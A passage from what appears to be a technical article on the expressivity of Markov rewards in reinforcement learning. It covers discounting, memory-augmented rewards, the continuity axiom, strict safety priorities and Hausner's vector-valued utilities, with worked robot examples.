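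So a discount factor of 1 yields total reward when totals converge and average reward when they grow steadily. A factor below 1 can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose one robot earns a reward of 2 an hour, while another loses 50 at the start and then earns 2.1 an hour. Without discounting, the second robot pulls ahead after 500 hours and stays ahead. With a factor of 0.99 per hour, the first robot's total is worth 200 and the second's only 160. Whether an initial loss that takes 500 hours to recover is worthwhile depends on the goal, and under the theorem the designer's preferences already determine the answer.

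Horizon continuity, one of Pitis's axioms, rules out average reward. A robot that works well for a million hours and then stands idle for ever has a long-run average of zero, the same as one that stops after an hour. Making it work longer before stopping never brings its average closer to that of a robot that keeps working. Designers must therefore either give up horizon continuity to use average reward, or keep the axiom and give less and less weight to the far future.

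### From answers to rewards

Bowling and colleagues also turn the theorem into a procedure for finding the rewards. The designer only has to rank the empty trajectory, each single step t, and each step done twice in a row, t·t. For the robot with 40 possible steps, that makes 81 outcomes. The algorithm finds their utilities by the same sorting and halving as before, then shifts the scale so that the empty trajectory gets 0.

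The reward r(t) is then the utility of the single step. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount factor is

γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1.

If a step has utility 2 and doing it twice has utility 3.8, its reward is 2 and its factor is 0.9. At ten questions per break-even point, the designer of the 40-step robot would have to answer roughly 800 questions about gambles, in addition to those needed for sorting. That is tedious but feasible, and the number of outcomes grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

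The formula breaks down when r(t) is 0, because it then divides zero by zero. In a chess program that gets a reward only at the end of the game, this happens at almost every move. The theorem still holds, and we can instead follow t with any trajectory h whose utility is not 0 and use γ(t) = (u(t·h) − r(t))/u(h). This also helps when a step cannot happen twice in a row, such as handing over the same parcel, because a designer may have no view on how good the repetition would be.

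Small rewards also make the computed factor inaccurate. Suppose r(t) is 0.01 and the true factor is 0.9, so that t·t has utility 0.019, and the answers determine each utility to within 0.001. The computed factor could then lie anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.22. Even much smaller errors matter, since Pitis calculates that raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady endless reward by more than 10 per cent. Choosing an h with a large utility reduces the problem, because the error in the answers is then divided by a larger number.

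The procedure relies on continuity, because without it some of the break-even gambles might not exist. Memorylessness does not require continuity and still makes sense when vectors replace single numbers.

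## Goals that fail the time axiom, and what added memory repairs

A designer may be willing to trade every outcome against every other and still have a goal that no Markov reward can express. One example is the robot that should leave a parcel only if it has a signature. Its trajectories have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and the designer can name a break-even gamble for each, so the goal satisfies continuity and the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It fails only the axiom about time. This failure is milder than a failure of continuity because the designer can repair it by adding memory to the reward.

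### Two counterexamples

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to do a task but can convey it only through a Markov reward. Alice states the task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which assigns one action to every state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and every other policy does worse. They give two examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express, each with two states and two actions.

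Suppose a robot shuttles between a north gate and a south gate, and at each gate it either rings a bell or flashes a light. Alice wants it to use a different signal at each gate and doesn't mind which goes where. The signals have no effect on where the robot goes next. If b and f are the rewards for bell and flash at each gate, the first round trip is worth:

- bell north, flash south: b(north) + γf(south)
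- flash north, bell south: f(north) + γb(south)
- bell at both: b(north) + γb(south)
- flash at both: f(north) + γf(south)

The two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones because each pair contains the same four terms. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the unacceptable ones. Later round trips repeat these values with more discounting, so they don't change this result.

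After a bell at the north gate, a flash at the south gate is better than a bell, but after a flash at the north gate it is worse. Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type of counterexample and trace it to temporal γ-indifference, an axiom under which a step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has the same problem if the agent may start on any square. A Markov reward that makes all four fixed-direction policies optimal makes every direction optimal on every square, so policies that change direction become optimal too.

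The other counterexample is of the steady-state type. Suppose a robot starts in a depot, where it can stay or leave for the yard. In the yard, it can ring its bell or keep quiet. Alice accepts only the policy "stay in the depot, but ring in the yard". The policy "stay in the depot, but keep quiet in the yard" produces identical behavior, because the robot never reaches the yard under either policy. Every reward therefore gives both policies the same return, even a reward that depends on the whole trajectory.

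Alice rejects the assumption that policies should be compared by the lotteries they produce. She violates none of the axioms, because they concern lotteries over trajectories and both policies produce the same lottery. Memory can't fix that, but a better description of the situation might. If Alice cares what the robot would do in the yard, presumably it might end up there one day. Once the robot has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting in the yard, the two policies produce different lotteries, and a Markov reward can favour the one Alice prefers.

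Some goals concern what could happen rather than what does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which does not require the agent ever to return. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalize each one. But the list changes with the environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses such a task in every environment.

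### Risk and the running total

Goals that involve risk often depend on the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. The designer wants a high total but dislikes variance, so each policy's score is its mean total minus λ times the variance. With a fair coin for the first draw, the scores are:

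| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Opposite of the draw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as the draw | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

When λ is above 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the draw, which guarantees a total of 1. No Markov reward can favour 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1.

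Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and recommend a larger state. This produces the right behaviour, because if the state records the draw, a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite number makes that choice optimal. But the variance penalty also violates independence. A total of 2 is better than a total of 1, so by independence a coin toss between 2 and 1 should be better than a coin toss with 1 on both sides. With λ = 3, the first toss scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, which is an odd preference because the first toss never gives less. Even with a larger state, therefore, no reward ranks all the lotteries as the variance penalty does.

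Economists usually model caution differently, with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Such a utility satisfies all four axioms. Suppose the utility is the square root of the total, and the agent can take 5 for certain or toss a coin for 11 or nothing. An agent with nothing so far should take the 5, because √5 is about 2.24, while the coin toss has an expected utility of half of √11, or about 1.66. An agent that already has 100 should toss the coin, because the toss has an expected utility of about 10.27, compared with 10.25 for taking the 5. The right choice depends on earlier winnings, so memorylessness fails.

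Adding the running total x to the state repairs this goal completely, because the designer can then set the reward for gaining r to √(x + r) − √x. This reward depends only on the latest step and the enlarged state, and the rewards sum to the utility of the whole trajectory. Abel and Ho mention recent work by Ávila Pires and others that uses a similar running total for goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

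Skalse and Abate show that, without the running total, two Markov rewards with the same constant discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all endless trajectories alike only if one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This rules out the standard risk-averse utilities, including the exponential one.

The exponential case depends on the constant factor, however. Let G be the undiscounted total and let the utility be u = 1 − e^(−aG), with a positive. Putting a step with reward r in front of a trajectory h gives

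u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−ar)) + e^(−ar)u(h),

which is a Markov reward with a discount factor of e^(−ar). Someone with this utility is just as cautious after winning 100 as before, so there is nothing to remember. As long as r is never negative, the factor stays at or below 1 and the goal satisfies all five axioms.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Combining two goals can also create a need for memory, even if each goal has a Markov reward of its own. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value fades quickly. Work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the two returns:

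| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But if the agent forgets that it has played and applies the same valuation the next day, playing once before working looks best again. The agent puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

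The preferences in the table also directly violate memorylessness. At the start, "play once, then work" beats "always work" by 3.20 to 3.00. When one step of play is added before both, "always work" wins by 3.20 to 3.18. The total is an ordinary utility that satisfies the four axioms, so the reversal is not due to a failure of continuity.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. If the combined preference satisfies the four axioms and is indifferent wherever all the separate objectives are, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. A Markov reward needs one discount factor for this sum, but a step multiplies differences in the value of play by 0.5 and differences in the value of work by 0.9. The factor would have to be 0.9 for two lotteries over futures that differ only in the value of work, and 0.5 for two that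 differ only in the value of play. So no Markov reward can represent the combined preference unless the objectives share a discount factor. The same problem arises for a household robot that serves one patient person and one impatient person.

The agent can fix this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor at every step. After one step, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent goes to work as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, far less than the full history.

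The drawback is that the preferences held at the first step govern everything afterwards. After ten steps, the weight of play relative to work is below 0.3 per cent and still falling, however much the agent's owners would enjoy some play by then. Pitis doubts that later generations should be bound in this way and proposes a compromise, historical discounting, that mixes some of the current weights back in at each step. If the mixing is slow enough, the agent in the example still plays once and then works. Early preferences gradually lose influence, but the agent is no longer fully consistent over time.

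### What to remember, and who remembers it

All these repairs add something to the state: whether there was a signature, which signal came last, the running total, or the current weights. At the extreme, the state holds the entire trajectory, and the history-dependent reward that the four axioms guarantee is then Markov. So any goal that satisfies the four axioms can be represented by a reward, and the time axiom determines how much memory that reward needs.

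*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest sufficient memory for a class of problems with a fixed end. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, each plan for the future is as good after one as after the other, and this remains true when any further step is added to both. A robot that reached the doorstep by the canal can share a memory state with one that came by the high street, provided both have a signature and the route no longer matters. If preferences can depend on the past in any way, few histories can be merged, and the memory grows with the length of the task. Haskell's axioms include a form of continuity, so the method does not extend to strict priorities.

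Each yes-or-no fact added to memory doubles the number of rewards. The robot with 40 possible steps needs 80 rewards if it remembers one such fact and 40,960 if it remembers ten. The agent must also gain experience in every combination of state and memory, unless it can work out that what it learned in one applies to another.

The reward and the agent may need different amounts of memory. In the example of the two gates, only the reward has to depend on the previous signal. The agent can follow a good policy, "bell north, flash south", without remembering anything. At the doorstep, a robot without memory cannot do well under any reward. If half of the customers sign, always leaving the parcel and always carrying it back both have an average utility of 0, while a robot that remembers the signature averages 0.5.

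This matters when a goal is about the designer's observations instead of the agent's, which the theorem of Bowling and colleagues also allows. If the designer's delivery report shows both the signature and the parcel, the reward can be Markov even if the robot's camera shows only a doorstep. The designer can also apply the discounting. If a reward of 1 follows steps with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the agent receives 0.45 and only has to add up its rewards. The reward can then express the goal, but the agent may still lack the information to pursue it.

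Designers can keep the reward's memory in a reward machine, a device with a finite number of internal states. Each step may change the internal state, which affects the reward. Two internal states are enough for the signature. Designers can also let the agent read the internal state if they want it to act on that memory.

Another option is to accept some error. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) presents an efficient algorithm that approximates a history-dependent utility with Markov rewards, and bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. This may well be better than using an enormous state when the task is long and depends only weakly on the past.

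### How the verdict depends on the form of the goal

Whether Markov reward is expressive enough depends a good deal on what counts as stating a goal:

| Form of the goal | When a Markov reward expresses it |
|---|---|
| One best policy, with a fixed action for each state | Always |
| A set of acceptable policies | Sometimes |
| A full ranking of policies | Rarely, for goals that combine several rewards |
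| A ranking of lotteries over trajectories | Exactly when the five axioms hold |

The first row is easy to prove. The designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The policy is then optimal, although policies that differ from it only in states they never reach are also optimal.

However, goals stated as single policies are hard to combine. Abel and Ho describe a rat that at one time wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and at another time wants the large piece and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for these two goals may send the rat straight to the large piece without getting either small one. To find the best route for all three pieces, one has to combine the goals before planning.

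Whether a Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies depends on whether they must all be equally good. Suppose Alice wants the shuttling robot to ring its bell at at least one gate, which makes three of the four policies acceptable. Any Markov reward that makes all three optimal also makes flashing at both gates optimal. But if Alice only needs the acceptable policies to score higher than the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for each bell and 0 for each flash is enough. A round trip is then worth 1 + γ, 1 or γ under the acceptable policies and 0 under the unacceptable one.

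Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It calculates how often each policy takes each step, with later visits discounted, and then solves a set of linear constraints on the rewards. They used it on randomly drawn sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples. But Abel and Ho go too far when they informally restate the 2021 theorem as saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

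Using several rewards can sometimes replace memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the two gates, one reward can count bells and another can count flashes, and a policy is acceptable only if both totals are above zero.

A full ranking of policies is more demanding, but it is useful because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward should also rank the mediocre policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal ranks policies by combining several expected returns, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Strict priorities meet this condition only in degenerate cases.

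*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard to compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic (a language for statements such as "eventually reach the door") can each express something that the other two cannot. The most expressive options appear too hard to optimise in general. The comparison covers only policies without memory, so a reward machine can make reward depend on the agent's past, but the agent cannot use the machine's state as memory when choosing actions.

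A set of acceptable policies is defined for a particular environment, and Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having a single reward that works in both. Rankings of lotteries avoid this difficulty, which also affects the other forms. If a preference over trajectories satisfies the five axioms, the same rewards and discount factors represent it in every environment.

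A goal that no Markov reward can represent may still have a best policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) identifies such goals, including some in environments where the agent sees only part of the state. Pursuing a goal without such a reward does not always require memory, either. For long-run average reward, policies based only on the current state are known to be optimal. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) extends this result to a setting that uses comparisons between pairs of outcomes instead of rewards.

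## Why a strict priority breaks the continuity axiom

A reward with memory can express a goal that fails only the axiom about time, because the other four axioms guarantee a utility for every trajectory. A strict priority fails one of those four, the continuity axiom. No utility function has an expected value that ranks options by that priority, so even a reward that depends on the whole trajectory can't express it.

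### The missing break-even point

Let A be a delivery in ten minutes, B a delivery in thirty minutes and C a badly hurt pedestrian. The designer prefers A to B and holds that no gain in speed makes up for any chance of C. Shakerinava and colleagues formalize this preference as an axiom called Safety First. A lottery is safe if it has no chance of C. Under this axiom, for any safe lotteries P and Q and any ε above 0, the lottery that gives C with probability ε and P otherwise is strictly worse than Q.

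It follows that A ≻ B ≻ C, so continuity requires some ε for which

(1−ε)A + εC ~ B.

There are only two cases to check:

- If ε is 0, the gamble is simply A, which is strictly better than B.
- If ε is above 0, the gamble is strictly worse than B, by Safety First.

The designer prefers the gamble to B when ε is 0 but prefers B for any ε above 0, so no value of ε makes the two equally good.

The argument needs two safe outcomes of different value. If the designer thought all safe outcomes equally good, a utility of 1 for each of them and 0 for C would represent the goal, and continuity would hold. A utility function can therefore represent "make injury as unlikely as possible", but continuity fails when the designer adds "and, other things being equal, be quick".

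### The three axioms that survive

Checking the other axioms requires a complete rule for comparing lotteries. Each lottery has a pair of numbers (s, v), where s is the chance of avoiding C and v is the expected value when A is worth 10, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The lottery with the higher s is better, and if the two values of s are equal, the lottery with the higher v is better. This ordering is called "lexicographic" because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

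Completeness holds because any two such pairs can be put in order, and transitivity holds because dictionary order has no cycles. For independence, suppose lotteries X and Y are each mixed with the same lottery Z, keeping X or Y with positive probability p. This multiplies the differences between X and Y in s and in v by p. Each difference keeps its sign, so the mixtures are ranked in the same order as X and Y.

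For example, let X give C with probability 0.001 and A otherwise, and let Y give B for certain. Their pairs are (0.999, 9.99) and (1, 1), so Y is better. Mixing each equally with C gives (0.4995, 4.995) and (0.5, 0.5), and Y is still better.

So a designer with a strict priority has no cyclic preferences that a money pump could exploit. Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that the three remaining axioms guarantee a utility, though it is a vector instead of a single number.

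### What a finite penalty does instead

Suppose the designer uses a single number anyway, with u(A) = 10, u(B) = 1 and u(C) = −M for some large M. The gamble's expected utility is

10(1−ε) − Mε = 10 − (10 + M)ε,

which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 9/(10 + M).

| Penalty M | The robot prefers the gamble to B when the chance of injury is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 9 in a thousand |
| 1,000,000 | about 9 in a million |
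| 1,000,000,000 | about 9 in a billion |

A larger M shrinks this range but never empties it. For any given chance of injury, some penalty is large enough to make the robot refuse it. If the chance is one in a billion, any M above 9 billion is large enough. But the designer has to choose one M for all chances, and whatever M is, the robot will accept a small enough chance of injury.

A larger prize also widens the range of acceptable injury chances. With M at 1,000,000, the robot would accept an almost one-half chance of injury for a safe outcome worth 1,000,001. The claim that no gain can offset an injury must therefore hold for prizes of every size as well as for every chance of injury.

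We can't tell from choices alone whether a designer has a strict priority or a very large M. If a designer with these values for A and B refuses the gamble at one in a million, we can conclude only that M is at least 8,999,990. Any finite list of refusals is compatible with some finite penalty. This is one reason it is hard to say whether anyone's preferences are discontinuous.

An infinite penalty does not help. Every gamble with any chance of C then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million chance of injury ties with certain injury. A robot that could not avoid all risk of injury would have no reason to reduce the risk. The infinite penalty also breaks independence, because A is better than C, but mixing each half and half with C makes them tie.

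### When a number can rank a strict priority

Whether a single number can represent a lexicographic order depends on what the designer is ranking.

| What the designer ranks by strict priority | Can a single number do it? |
|---|---|
| Countably many sure outcomes | Yes, always |
| A continuum of sure outcomes | No, if each level of the first objective allows different levels of the second |
| Lotteries, even over three outcomes | Not by its expected value |

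Countable outcomes are ones that can be written in a list, even an endless one. Suppose that an outcome consists of a number of injuries and a number of parcels. The score

−injuries + parcels/(parcels + 1)

ranks all such outcomes by strict priority. Twenty parcels and no injuries score about 0.95, while a million parcels and one injury score slightly less than 0. The fraction never reaches 1, so no number of parcels makes up for an injury.

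A similar trick works for any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set. Each outcome in a list gets a weight, starting with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and its score is the total weight of everything ranked strictly below it. A better outcome scores higher than a worse one because its total includes everything below the worse one, plus the worse one itself. Finite trajectories built from a finite set of steps are countable, so a numerical score can represent any such ranking of single trajectories, however strict its priorities.

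With a continuum of outcomes, there may be no numerical score that represents a strict priority. Suppose an outcome records how close the robot came to a pedestrian, which can be any distance between 0 and 1 metre, and whether the parcel was early or late. Distance has strict priority. For each distance x, (x, early) must score higher than (x, late), which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different distances can't overlap, because both outcomes at the greater distance rank above both at the smaller one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more distances than fractions, so no score can represent this ranking.

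The economist Gerard Debreu found the general condition for a ranking to have a numerical score. As *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) states it, a ranking of an uncountable set has such a score exactly when some countable subset Q is order-dense, meaning that whenever a is worse than b and neither is in Q, some member of Q lies strictly between them. In the robot's case, nothing lies between (x, late) and (x, early), so Q would have to include at least one of the two for every distance x and could not be countable. A condition of this kind holds automatically for countable sets, as *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) points out. The textbook example of a ranking that fails the condition is the lexicographic order on a square, which *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) also uses.

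For lotteries, three outcomes are enough to cause a failure. Any three numbers in the right order rank A, B and C correctly as sure outcomes, but no such numbers give the lotteries expected values that respect the priority. The failure remains even without a continuum of lotteries. If probabilities must be fractions, the lotteries over A, B and C are countable, so some score ranks them, but that score cannot be an expected utility because there is always a fraction between 0 and 9/(10 + M). *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) makes the corresponding point about the positive results, that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on the mixing of lotteries, needs no notion of which outcomes are close to each other, and is independent of Debreu's.

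The difference matters in practice because a designer may test a reward only on sure outcomes, and the score for injuries and parcels ranks all of those correctly. But a robot that maximises the score's expected value would give up one certain parcel, worth 0.5, for a gamble worth about 0.93, with a 1 per cent chance of an injury and no parcels and a 99 per cent chance of twenty parcels.

### Other versions of the axiom

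Economists have used several continuity axioms, and perhaps a strict priority could satisfy a weaker one. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, stress that there is no single standard version. These are the usual ones for lotteries:

| Version | Requirement | How strict priority violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | If X ≿ Y ≿ Z, some mixture of X and Z is as good as Y | No mixture of A and C is as good as B |
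| Archimedean (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some mixture is worse, with both probabilities above 0 | No such mixture of A and C is better than B |
| Mixture continuity (Herstein and Milnor) | If a weak preference between a mixture and a fixed lottery holds for a sequence of probabilities, it holds at their limit | B beats the mixture of A and C as the chance of C approaches 0, but loses to it at 0 |
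| Aumann's weak version | If Y mixed with any positive chance of X is better than Z, then Z is not better than Y | See the coin tosses below |

The name "Archimedean" comes from a property of lengths. However long a stick is, enough copies of a shorter one laid end to end will be longer. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, interpret a comparison of this kind to mean that one difference in value is at most finitely many times greater than another. Under the Archimedean axiom, this holds for every pair of strict differences. A strict priority violates the axiom because no multiple of the step from B up to A is as large as the step from B down to C.

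The mixtures of A and C do not violate Aumann's weak version, so a different example is needed. Let Y be a coin toss between B and C, and let Z be a coin toss between A and C. Both carry a 50 per cent chance of injury, and Z is better because A is better than B. Now mix Y with any chance of A, however small. The chance of injury falls below 50 per cent, so the mixture is better than Z. The axiom forbids Y from being worse than Z when every such mixture is better than Z. McCarthy and colleagues note that even this axiom, which is weaker than the Archimedean one when independence holds, excludes the lexicographic order on a square.

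The coin tosses also show that, under strict priority, the designer who refuses any added risk for the sake of speed will give up any amount of speed to reduce an existing risk even slightly.

A strict priority violates the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity as well as the break-even version, because it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but has no break-even point, and adding either axiom to those three guarantees one. Suppose X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and raise the chance of X in a mixture of X and Z from 0 to 1. Given completeness, transitivity and independence, the mixture gets steadily better, so it switches from worse than Y to better than Y at a single probability. Under mixture continuity, the mixture at that probability is both at least as good as Y and at most as good, so the two are equally good. Under the Archimedean axiom, if the mixture there were better or worse than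 Y, it would stay so after a small change in the probability, and the switch would lie elsewhere, so the two must again be equally good.

The versions are no longer equivalent when other axioms fail. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) points out that without independence or a similar condition, the Archimedean property is weaker than mixture continuity. Without completeness, a preference can satisfy mixture continuity and still fail the Archimedean axiom. In one example from McCarthy and colleagues, the preference ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good in every respect, and otherwise leaves them unranked.

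### Rankings of policies

An agent's environment makes only some lotteries available, so a single reward might rank those correctly even though it would fail on others. Skalse and Abate study this possibility for strict priorities. They take several Markov rewards in order of priority, compare policies by the expected return from the first, and use each later one only to break exact ties. They show that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward with the same discount factor can rank all policies in the same order, when policies that choose actions at random are included.

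Their theorem about weighted sums explains why it usually can't. If a single reward reproduces a ranking based on the expected returns from rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, then some weighted sum

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

also reproduces it. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each step on average, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that step, so it is a linear function of the counts. If two policies have the same return on every original reward, the rule ties them, and the single reward must tie them too. Its return therefore cannot change in any direction in which all the original returns stay fixed. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the original ones.

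No weighted sum gives safety strict priority over speed. If speed has a weight of 0, it can't break ties in safety, and if it has a positive weight, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small loss of safety. Consider one state with three actions A, B and C, whose rewards for safety and speed are (0, 10), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With a weight of M on safety and 1 on speed, the actions are worth 10, 1 and −M. A policy that takes C with probability ε and A otherwise beats "always B" whenever ε is below 9/(10 + M), as in the lottery.

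Skalse and Abate also derive the corollary for strict priorities in another way, using a theorem from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. The theorem is that if two non-trivial rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders, they rank all policies identically.

The proof is short if an agent may choose between policies at random at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Since the two rewards never conflict, some policy G is best under both and some policy W is worst under both. Any policy π is exactly as good as a mixture that follows G with some probability and W otherwise. Call that probability α under the first reward and β under the second. If α and β differed, a mixture that follows G with a probability halfway between them would beat π under one reward and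 lose to it under the other, which would be a conflict. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank policies the same way. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that returns are linear in visit counts.

Suppose a single reward R reproduced the strict priority of safety over speed. R would never rank a less safe policy above a safer one, so by the theorem it would rank all policies exactly as safety alone does. But it would then rank any two equally safe policies as equal, even when the strict priority prefers the faster one.

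The corollary requires two non-trivial rewards whose rankings are neither identical nor exact opposites. If nobody is ever in the robot's way, safety is trivial and speed alone determines the ranking of policies. If safety and speed rank all policies identically, or in exactly opposite orders, then policies that tie on safety also tie on speed, so safety alone determines the ranking. An environment with one state and two actions always falls under these exceptions, because a single probability describes each policy. The corollary can therefore apply only if there is a third action or a second state.

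The result also depends on random policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and a substitute reward omits the kitchen. The two rewards are not equivalent, but they never rank two of the eight possible sets of rooms in opposite orders. They can do so when the robot chooses rooms at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 1.5 on average under the true reward and 0.5 under the substitute, while always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both.

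Skalse and colleagues state that, on any finite set of policies, every reward has such a non-equivalent, non-conflicting second reward if at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a second reward can only rank the two policies as the first does, reverse their order or tie them.

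Strict priorities are also easier to express over a finite set of policies, because the set has a smallest non-zero difference in safety. A large enough finite penalty makes that difference outweigh every difference in speed.

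## Rewards as ordered vectors when continuity is dropped

Preferences that break the continuity axiom can still have a utility, but each outcome may then need several numbers instead of one. Melvin Hausner proved this in 1954. In its general form, Hausner's theorem is that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a utility u whose values are vectors, with two properties:

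1. A ≿ B exactly when u(A) equals u(B) or is higher in lexicographic order, where the first component in which they differ decides;
2. the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, in each component separately.

Adding continuity to Hausner's three axioms reduces the vector to one component, which is the case the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers. Without continuity, the number of components has no general limit and may be infinite.

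### A single number or a strict priority

If preferences satisfy the three axioms, either a single number represents them or they contain a strict priority somewhere. Shakerinava and colleagues find this the remarkable part of the theorem. It had long been clear that a single number can't represent a lexicographic order, but the theorem also shows that, under these axioms, nothing else prevents a single number from representing preferences. A designer who wants safety to weigh heavily without always overriding speed must therefore set a finite exchange rate between the two or give up one of the axioms.

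Giving up independence would be the most drastic choice. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) presents independence as the essence of expected utility, since support for completeness and continuity has been doubtful from the start.

The strict priority arises as follows. Suppose X ≻ Y ≻ Z and no mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. As the chance of X rises, the mixture switches from worse than Y to better than Y at a single probability. Let M be the mixture at that probability, and suppose M is better than Y. Then any reduction in the chance of X makes the mixture worse than Y, so the advantage of M over Y is smaller than any fraction of the advantage of X over Z. The designer cares about the smaller advantage but will give it up for the slightest chance of the larger one. If M is worse than Y, the same argument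 applies to the advantage of Y over M.

The switch can come in the middle of the range. Let A again be a delivery in ten minutes, B a delivery in thirty and C a badly hurt pedestrian. A coin toss between A and C ranks between B and C. A mixture of B and C is better than the toss if the chance of B is above one half, and worse otherwise. At exactly one half, both carry the same risk of injury, but the toss is better because its delivery is faster. No mixture of B and C is therefore exactly as good as the toss.

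Strict priorities can also arise outside safety. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, describes an investor who ranks gambles by expected return and, when expected returns are equal, prefers the smaller variance. This rule satisfies independence, whereas ranking gambles by the mean minus a multiple of the variance violates it. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so when two gambles have equal means, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller mean square. The utility of a return x is therefore the vector (x, −x²). A certain return of 1 has utility (1, −1), and a coin toss between 0 and 2 has expected utility (1, −2), so the investor takes the certain return. If the 2 is raised to 2.01, the investor takes the toss because its expected return is now 1.005.

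### Sorting differences by size

The proof of Hausner's theorem starts from differences between lotteries and sorts them into classes, each infinitely larger than the next. Suppose X ≻ Y and S ≻ T. McCarthy and colleagues define the difference between X and Y as infinitely larger than the difference between S and T if, for every ε above 0 and up to 1,

εX + (1−ε)T ≻ εY + (1−ε)S.

The left-hand lottery has a small chance of the better item in the first pair and a large chance of the worse item in the second. If it is preferred for every positive ε, then any chance of getting X instead of Y outweighs an almost certain chance of getting S instead of T. In the robot example, X is B, Y is C, S is A and T is B. The condition becomes B ≻ εC + (1−ε)A for every positive ε, which means the designer refuses to risk an injury for a faster delivery.

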